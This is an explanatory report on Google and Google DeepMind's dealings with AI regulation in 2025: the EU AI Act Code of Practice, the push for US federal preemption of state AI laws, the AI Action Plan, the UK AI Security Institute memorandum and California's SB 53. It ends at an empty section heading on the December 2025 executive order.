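# Google DeepMind and AI governance in 2025: the EU Code of Practice, US federal preemption and the UK AI Security Institute

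## Who speaks for Google, and the rules and bodies it dealt with in 2025

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops Gemini, a family of models that can write, program and work with images, sound and video. In 2025 Google dealt with three governments over the rules for its most capable models. It signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, though it objected to parts of both. It asked the US federal government to override state AI laws. It also expanded its work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, after a dispute over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

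The resulting documents differ considerably in legal force. The European code is based on legal duties, and breaching those duties can lead to fines. Google could withdraw from its British memorandum without breaking any law, and its filing in Washington was a non-binding request.

### Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind

Google is Alphabet's main subsidiary, and Google DeepMind is part of Google. Claridge (2025), in *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal*, calls it "Google's AI research lab". The lab began in 2010 as DeepMind, a London start-up. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, one of Google's own research teams, in 2023. The lab's headquarters are still in London, while Google's are in Mountain View, California.

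In practice, the three commitments described here are Google's, whichever part of the company handled the discussions and even if a document's title names Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is with Google LLC, the American operating company, and uses "Google DeepMind" only as a short name for it. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists Google among the signatories and has no separate entry for the laboratory. When Britain and South Korea announced a set of safety pledges in 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed "Google / Google DeepMind", although the pledges themselves name only Google.

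Kent Walker, President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet, speaks for the company on policy. He joined Google in 2006 and, according to the Internet Governance Forum's profile *Mr. Kent Walker*, oversees its legal, government affairs, content policy and philanthropy teams. Walker said Google would sign the European code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, speaks for the laboratory and signed the British memorandum. The laboratory also has its own policy and governance staff. Tom Lue, then its General Counsel and Head of Governance, welcomed the 2024 pledges on its behalf. William Isaac and Owen Larter wrote its announcement of the wider British partnership, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025).

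The two groups tend to write about different things. Walker's statement on the European code is mostly about growth, delay and trade secrets. Isaac and Larter write about joint research, such as ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is probably a division of labour more than a disagreement, but someone who reads only one group will get a one-sided view of Google's position.

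### The EU AI Act

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, describes the Act as the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. Most of the law concerns uses of AI. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts conditions on other uses, such as sorting job applications with software.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which underlie many different products. Its definition, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models* by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into various other systems or applications. It excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission has issued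 guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company has its seat. Every provider must:

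- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, on request;
- give the businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU, such as Google, must also appoint a representative there. Some open-source models escape part of this list.

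Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties also apply to open-source models.

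### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out providers' obligations in fairly general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one detailed way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting over three rounds of consultation. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people and organisations took part and sent in over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate means of showing compliance.

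Signing the Code is voluntary. The Act's duties bind signatories and non-signatories alike, and the Code changes only how a company shows that it has met them. The Commission looks mainly at whether a signatory is keeping to the Code, while a non-signatory must explain what it does instead and persuade the Commission that this is adequate. Meta, which had said it would not sign, must therefore meet the same documentation and copyright policy requirements as Google.

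The Commission says the Code adds nothing to the law. Google did not entirely accept this, and in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* it complained of "departures from EU copyright law".

### Federal preemption

In the United States, the dispute was over which level of government should make the rules. Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a matter. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not spell out, either because a company could not obey both laws or because federal rules already cover the whole field.

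For AI, the second route offered companies little in 2025 because Congress had passed no general AI statute, which left little for state laws to conflict with. Overriding state AI laws therefore required Congress to act, and Google's March 2025 filing to the White House asked for federal preemption. A narrower version, a moratorium, reached a vote in the Senate that summer. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years, and it can do so without replacing them with a federal rule.

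### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's policy programme for AI. President Trump ordered it on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179. On 6 February the administration asked the public what the plan should contain, and emphasised keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" away from private companies. The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses, including Google's.

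The finished plan appeared in July. It lists policies for federal agencies to pursue, so unlike the AI Act it puts no duty on Google, and it cannot by itself displace a state law.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers told Parliament that month that it would also get a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems in two years. Its tests cover skills that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or planning work with dangerous biological agents, and how easily a user can get round a model's safeguards. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards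 of every system it tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. It "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and giving it that power would take legislation. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI still lacked these powers in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted their absence among ten critical gaps in British AI policy. The committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

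AISI's parent department in 2025 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed the memorandum with Google. The government merged DSIT with the business department in July 2026, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026).

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies, including Google, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and others joined later. The full text, with eight numbered commitments, is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those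 thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France.

Much of the wording leaves room for judgement. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They should be open with the public about how they carry out the pledges, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share any details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their "home governments", defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though its laboratory is in London, so the pledges give the British government no clear claim to see a Gemini model before release.

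There is also no penalty for breaking the pledges. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them on the day but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Three kinds of obligation

A legal duty binds Google whether or not it agrees. For example, the AI Act requires Google to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce such duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

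The Code of Practice is voluntary but tied to a legal duty. Google chose to sign it, and the AI Office wants the signature of someone with authority to bind the company, according to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that stops following the Code does not break the AI Act by that alone, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance and would have to satisfy the Commission some other way.

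A pledge or memorandum with no legal force depends on goodwill and reputation. In the British memorandum of December 2025, Google promised to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", creates no financial commitments and lasts 36 months. If Google withheld a model, AISI could complain privately or publicly, but it could not enforce the memorandum in court.

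The same work can fall under more than one of these headings. EU law requires Google to test a new Gemini model for dangerous abilities if the model is in the systemic-risk class, while letting AISI run its own tests on that model is voluntary.

### Events of 2025

- **10 February:** The AI Action Summit opens in Paris.
- **13 March:** Google files its comments on the AI Action Plan with the White House.
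- **25 March:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro in an experimental version.
- **1 July:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **10 July:** The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- **23 July:** The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **30 July:** Google announces that it will sign the Code.
- **2 August:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
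- **29 August:** Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **11 December:** The UK government and Google DeepMind announce their memorandum of understanding.

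## Signing the EU Code of Practice: what Google accepted and what it objected to

### Google's objections in February 2025

In February 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, Google's Kent Walker told POLITICO that it was "too soon to tell" whether the company would sign. He called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" at a time when Europe wanted to become more competitive. He objected in particular to the requirements on copyright and third-party testing, arguing that such requirements went beyond the Code's purpose, repeated existing rules or burdened the industry (Haeck, 2025, *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says*).

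Walker was talking about the second of three drafts. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies were expected under that draft to publish a summary of their copyright policy, check that third-party datasets complied with copyright law, and document the suppliers' assurances. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that "significant updates will likely occur", so companies could still hope to change the text by objecting.

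### What changed by July

The third draft followed in March and the final Code in July. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 18 commitments and the final Code has 12, but the drafters merged some commitments rather than dropping them. For example, the third draft's separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life became part of the final Code's commitment on safety frameworks.

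Some of the copyright rules became stricter and others looser. The law firm Slaughter and May traced the main changes, as did COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a commentary by an association that campaigns for users' rights. Several changes concern how rightsholders opt out of having AI trained on their work. They most often do so with robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit.

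| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Companies check copyright compliance | No commitment |
| Summary of copyright policy | Second draft: companies publish one | Encouragement only |
| Opt-out signals other than robots.txt | Best efforts | Firm commitment |
| Complaints from rightsholders | Third draft: no express duty to act | Duty to act within a reasonable time |
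| Infringing outputs | Third draft: limits on "memorisation" of training material | Technical safeguards against infringing copies |

Signatories to the final version still commit to publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, as the full text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) shows. COMMUNIA therefore slightly overstated the loss when it regretted that this version left behind "all public disclosure commitments".

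Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies were still complaining about "burdensome" external risk assessments after the third draft. The final Code kept third-party testing for models with systemic risk, despite Walker's objections. A company may skip the testing only if its new model is no riskier than an existing safe one, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

### The statement of 30 July

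Walker announced in a three-paragraph statement that Google would sign the Code, along with other companies, including American ones, in the hope that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. He wrote that the final version served Europe's economic goals better than the early text had. He was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe because of departures from EU copyright law, steps that "slow approvals", and requirements that "expose trade secrets". Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate, and to continue arguing for a "pro-innovation approach".

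The statement also supported its case for quick deployment with a forecast that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to the EU's economy by 2034. That figure is the top of the €1.2–1.4 trillion range in Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), a study that Google commissioned. Brittin (2024) had given the full range in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*, when he presented the study as Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025), also by Implement Consulting Group, put the same 8% gain at €1.2 trillion.

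The 8% estimate depends on businesses across the EU adopting generative AI widely. The consultancy's estimate falls to 5% if workers do not move successfully into new jobs, and to 2% if adoption comes five years late. The study supports Google's view that delay is expensive, but it was published in September 2024, when work on the Code had just begun, and cannot show that the Code causes delay. Even if the Code held up a few models for several weeks, that would be far less than a five-year delay in adoption across the economy.

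### What Google committed to

Google signed all three chapters and did not opt out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

The **transparency** chapter details the Act's documentation duties. Google must keep the documents for ten years after a model reaches the market and answer questions from businesses that build on the model, normally within 14 days. When the AI Office requests documentation, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The Code encourages companies to publish this material but does not require it.

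The **copyright** chapter requires Google to have a written copyright policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Google's crawlers must not bypass paywalls, and they must avoid websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Google must also ban infringing uses in its terms and give rightsholders a way to complain. Because Google also runs a search engine, publishers might hesitate to opt out of AI training for fear of disappearing from its search results. The Code encourages signatories to prevent this but does not require them to.

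The **safety and security** chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its chairs and vice-chairs named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. Before Google releases such a model, it must assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

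Google decides what level of each risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the choice and may release the model only if the risks stay within that level. It then explains its reasoning and test results to the AI Office in a Model Report. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months. It must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

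Signing the Code does not prove that Google complies with the law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The copyright chapter leaves copyright law to the courts, so a rightsholder can still sue a company that has followed every measure. However, Slaughter and May noted that the Commission promised the AI Office would treat new signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing.

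### Google, xAI and Meta

Google could have signed only part of the Code, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it signed just the safety and security chapter. xAI therefore has to show the AI Office by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

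Meta did not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had already criticised the draft in February. On 18 July he said that the final Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

All three companies disliked the copyright rules or the Code's reach, so their objections do not explain why they chose differently. Signing had practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the European Commission, the signatories also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies and officials apply the Code consistently. Google can use the taskforce to argue about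 how the Code works in practice, a point its statement had stressed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta refused and xAI signed only part of the Code, which shows that the companies had a real choice.

### Departures from EU copyright law

Google did not name the measures it had in mind. EU law already lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, provided they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The Code cannot change that law, but it commits signatories to some things the law does not spell out. Google was most likely objecting to the complaints procedure, the safeguards against infringing outputs, and the commitment to respect opt-out signals that no standards body has adopted yet.

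If "departures" means extra duties of this kind, Google has a modest point. It accepted those duties when it signed the copyright chapter, which it could have declined to sign, as xAI did.

Some people think the Code is instead more lenient than the law. Slaughter and May pointed to a European Parliament report that questioned whether training generative AI counts as text and data mining. If it does not, companies may need permission before they copy protected works for training, and a code built on opt-outs would be too weak.

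### Steps that slow approvals

The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. Google must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Google must also have "confirmed" its safety framework at least two weeks before release, but the Code defines this as approval through the company's internal procedures.

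The preparation can still take time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and gives the same period as an example of how long a public call for outside evaluators should stay open. Running the call before the tests would take about eight weeks in total, though a company could avoid much of the delay by looking for evaluators early. Since Walker had objected to third-party testing in February, this may be what he meant by "approvals".

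The Act also gives the Commission powers that apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. The Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can intervene when it sees a problem, but Google does not need its permission for each release.

### Exposure of trade secrets

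This reservation has the firmest basis in the text. The Model Report must describe how Google trained the model and include its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. It must also outline the techniques Google plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. If Google finds a new design that makes models much more efficient, it may have to report that too. Competitors would find this information very useful, and Google may not black out any of it unless national security law requires it to.

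However, the information goes to the regulator, not to competitors. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and keep the material secure. Outside evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it. Google can remove sensitive commercial details from any public summary of the report that the Code calls for. The main remaining risk is a leak or theft from the AI Office or an evaluator.

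In March, Google had also complained to the US government about EU disclosure rules. Some of these, such as the requirement to publish a summary of training content, are in the AI Act itself and would have applied even if Google had refused to sign the Code.

### Did companies use the threat of not signing to weaken the Code?

Some critics thought the companies' influence was the larger problem. Paul Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, which works on AI governance, made this case shortly before the final text appeared. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the Commission had held separate meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version. In their account, some officials had come to judge the Code by whether Big Tech signed it, so a company could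 ask for concessions in return for its signature.

Nemitz and Oueslati saw a familiar tactic of complaining first and complying later. They recalled that Google had once claimed it could not handle removal requests under the "right to be forgotten", but now handles very large numbers of them smoothly. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune (2025) in March that American pressure may have helped to water down the Code, and that concessions to the Trump administration "would never be enough".

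The industry replied that the drafts went beyond the Act, so cutting them back was a correction. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* made this argument after the third draft, warning that overreach would disadvantage signatories and calling for a text fully aligned with the Act.

The drafts partly support the critics. Companies no longer have to check third-party datasets or publish a summary of their copyright policy. But COMMUNIA reported that all categories of stakeholders had criticised the dataset checks, so removing them was not only a concession to Google. Other rules became stricter in the final round, when the US companies reportedly had special access. The law firm Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter "significantly raises the bar for compliance" compared with the third draft, because firm commitments had replaced "best efforts".

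The companies clearly had influence, and Walker's "too soon to tell" remark was one way they used it. There is much less evidence that the code was weakened overall, at least on copyright and external testing, the two subjects Walker had singled out.

### Deadlines for old and new models

The Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This deadline applies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the British dispute.

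Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so the legal duties applied to it from the first day. But the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than eight months later.

The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation of a new model if the new model performs no better on relevant tests than a "safe reference model" and shows no sign of greater risk. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Google might, for example, be able to skip outside evaluation of a small new Gemini model by comparing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

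### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, including for refusing an information request, Stan reported. Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $350 billion, so the percentage is the relevant limit for Google, and a 3% fine on the whole group would be roughly $10.5 billion.

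The Commission's ability to use these powers will depend partly on its staff. When the Code came out, Zacherl and the other chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They praised the existing staff but thought there were too few of them, and worried that nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

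In July 2026, Google signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Such labelling became mandatory for companies on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Signing this code did not change Google's commitments on systemic risk.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 as a voluntary document. It describes dangerous capabilities that a future model might have and the safeguards each would require. Under the Code, a framework of this kind is one of the main documents the AI Office uses to judge a signatory.

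Samwald and colleagues set out what Google's framework must contain. Google has to define levels of risk, explain which safeguards each level requires and estimate when its models will pass the highest level reached so far. It must also describe whether and how governments or other outsiders have a say in its release decisions. At least once a year after a model's release, it has to check whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it. Google must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, and every update to it, within five business days of approving it internally.

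Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, less than two months after Google announced that it would sign. The new version added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. This brought the framework closer to the Code, although the timing alone does not prove that the Code was the reason. The published version does not fully show whether Google complies, because the Code lets companies leave out sensitive details. Only the AI Office can compare the full framework with what Google promised.

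## Federal preemption and the US AI Action Plan

### What Google asked for in March 2025

Google told the White House what it wanted from American AI policy in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The 12-page document is dated 13 March, the same month the third draft of the European Code appeared. Google's main legal request was that the administration support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models. It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and wanted one national framework focused on national security. The response also covers energy, export controls and government purchasing.

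Google also set out what it thought good AI rules would look like:

- Regulators should deal with particular uses of AI, mostly under the rules that each sector already has. Google's example was that autocorrect does not pose the same risks as a tool in an emergency room.
- Companies should be able to train models on publicly available copyrighted material under fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions.
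- Whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should bear the liability for that step. Developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model.
- Governments should not force companies to disclose trade secrets, or details that would help people get round a model's safeguards. Google preferred model cards and technical reports, which it called "already an industry norm".
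- The Commerce Department should create voluntary evaluations for major risks, and the government should be able to test for dangers it knows best, such as cyberattacks and nuclear or biological weapons.
- Other countries should accept the results when a developer has worked with its own government on testing.

Google asked the US government for a broader copyright exception than European law allows. EU law lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, but Google did not mention an opt-out. It wrote that training AI on copyrighted material does not significantly affect rightsholders, which many authors and publishers dispute.

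The request on liability does not quite follow from the principle behind it. A hospital that uses Gemini to sort patients controls that use, and Google may not know about it. But Google controls how it trains Gemini and which safeguards the model has at release. Those decisions matter a great deal if someone uses a model to plan a biological attack, and a rule that developers are never liable for misuse would not account for them.

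### Home government testing

Google summed up its proposal for international testing as "test once, run everywhere". It would cover models with capabilities that matter for national security, and would work in four steps:

1. The US government identifies the dangerous capabilities and develops standards and tests with industry.
2. An American developer shows that it has worked with the US government on narrow, rigorous assessments.
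3. Other governments accept the American evaluation under reciprocity agreements.
4. The developer can sell in those countries without further government evaluations.

Fortune (2025) interpreted the proposal as a norm under which only a company's home government would "get to deeply evaluate its models". For Gemini, that would be the US government. AISI could still test Gemini if Google agreed, but Britain could no longer choose to require its own tests as a condition of sale. The EU would have to give up more, because the Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models.

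There are good reasons to avoid repeating some tests. Few governments have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, and each additional tester adds a risk that sensitive information will leak. Repeated tests also take up developers' staff time.

However, other governments would have to trust Washington to be strict with some of America's most valuable companies. They would also depend on American testers to look for risks that mainly affect other countries, such as voter manipulation in less widely spoken languages. Google asked only that developers "demonstrate collaboration" with their home government, and did not say that their models would have to pass its tests. Since Google also wanted American evaluations to be voluntary, a foreign government might have to admit a model that had done badly in tests. The proposal is more convincing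 for classified weapons tests than as a general replacement for foreign testing.

### The case for preemption

Google argued that frontier AI is a national matter, that differing state laws would slow its development, and that a single federal framework would work better.

National security is the best reason for federal control. A model trained in one state is available in all of them, and federal agencies know more than states about weapons and foreign threats. But states have long protected their residents against dangerous products, including those sold nationwide. Congress often sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, so states can have a role in regulating a subject even when it is nationally important.

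Google's warning about a "patchwork" mostly concerned future laws. According to Brookings, the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced models was a law California passed in September 2025, six months after Google's filing. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) noted that many existing state laws dealt with other matters, such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. State laws can also differ without conflicting. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 allows 72 hours, so a company can obey both by meeting the shorter deadline. Google gave no example of two state laws that a frontier developer could not obey at the same time.

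Google wrote that fragmented rules "would slow the development of AI", but did not estimate by how much. President Trump later added, in his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that the burden falls hardest on start-ups. That worry is reasonable for laws on AI uses, which can affect small firms, but it matters less for laws on frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Google has a large legal department and already has to document its models for the EU.

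The biggest objection to preemption is that the main proposals of 2025 would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which makes the case for a single set of rules much weaker. Congress considered a moratorium that set no safety standards for frontier models. Trump called for a national standard in his December order but told officials to act against state laws before one existed. Google did ask for a federal framework, but one with few duties for developers. It wanted voluntary evaluations, no liability for misuse and generally no "regulatory checkpoints" on model development.

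### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the tax and spending bill of summer 2025, rather than passing an AI statute with its own standards and a clause overriding state law. In the Senate, supporters made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal funds.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a result that Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* called "decisive". The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican fell through.

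Google's March filing did not ask for a moratorium. In a short summary of the filing, Google again spoke of preempting state rules "on frontier AI development", which is narrower than a ban on enforcing state AI laws in general. But the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the ten-year ban. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members included all four companies, campaigned for it openly.

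These reports make it likely that Google wanted the moratorium to pass. They are weaker evidence of its views than the filing because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and a trade association speaks for many members. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) later named Google among the companies that had warned about the burden of state laws and pushed for federal legislation.

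### How the AI Action Plan compared with Google's requests

The administration published its plan three weeks after the Senate vote. The comparison below uses the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Google's request | The Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws on frontier models | No preemption, but possible funding limits for states with burdensome AI rules |
| Regulation of uses through existing sector rules | Broadly similar, with pilot projects in sectors such as healthcare and energy |
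| Copyright exceptions for training | Nothing |
| Liability for whoever controls each step | No general rule, but a review of Federal Trade Commission cases that "unduly burden AI innovation" |
| No forced disclosure of trade secrets | No specific promise, but opposition to "burdensome regulations" in international bodies |
| Voluntary federal evaluations | Evaluations in partnership with developers |
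| Home government testing | More American testing, but no plan for other countries to accept the results |
| "Balanced" export controls | More AI exports to allies, but stricter enforcement on chips |

The plan came closest to Google's requests on evaluations, where it gave the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that works on AI testing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Tech Policy Press that the plan increased oversight while keeping "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". Google had asked for much the same combination.

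The plan offered Google much less on state laws. It directed agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, but a state willing to lose that money could keep its law. The plan also called for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to check whether state rules interfered with the agency's work, and it opposed federal interference with states' right to pass "prudent laws".

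The plan did not define "burdensome", as CFO Dive reported, so states could not easily tell which laws put their funding at risk. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called this "a significant threat" because it might affect so many grants.

The plan also included a condition Google had not requested, that federal agencies should buy a large language model only if its developer keeps it "objective" and does not build in an ideological slant. Google sells AI to the government, so the condition could affect how it designs Gemini.

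Google does not appear to have published a response to the plan. The day after the plan's release, the White House collected dozens of favourable comments in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The press release quoted Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, among others, but not Google or Alphabet. NetChoice and TechNet, two trade groups to which Google belongs, praised the plan. Google's absence from the press release is weak evidence that it disagreed with the plan.

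### California's SB 53

California soon enacted the kind of law Google wanted Washington to override. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

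Google had opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies concerned about the bill's effect on innovation. SB 1047 would have made developers follow safety rules before developing a model, while SB 53 relies mainly on transparency.

Google does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, and Tech Policy Press reported that Meta called the new law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased" with it. An analysis for the California Assembly listed the Chamber of Progress as opposed, while TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. Google has ties to all three groups, but their positions are not necessarily its own.

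SB 53 meets several objections in Google's filing. Developers can leave trade secrets out of what they publish, and they send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state confidentially. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also barred cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules, which prevents a patchwork within California.

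Google already published a safety framework and model cards, so complying with SB 53 should take fairly little extra work. Its remaining objection would be that a state made the rules. That objection is serious if many states pass different laws, but it is hard to show that SB 53 alone slows Google down.

### The executive order of December 2025

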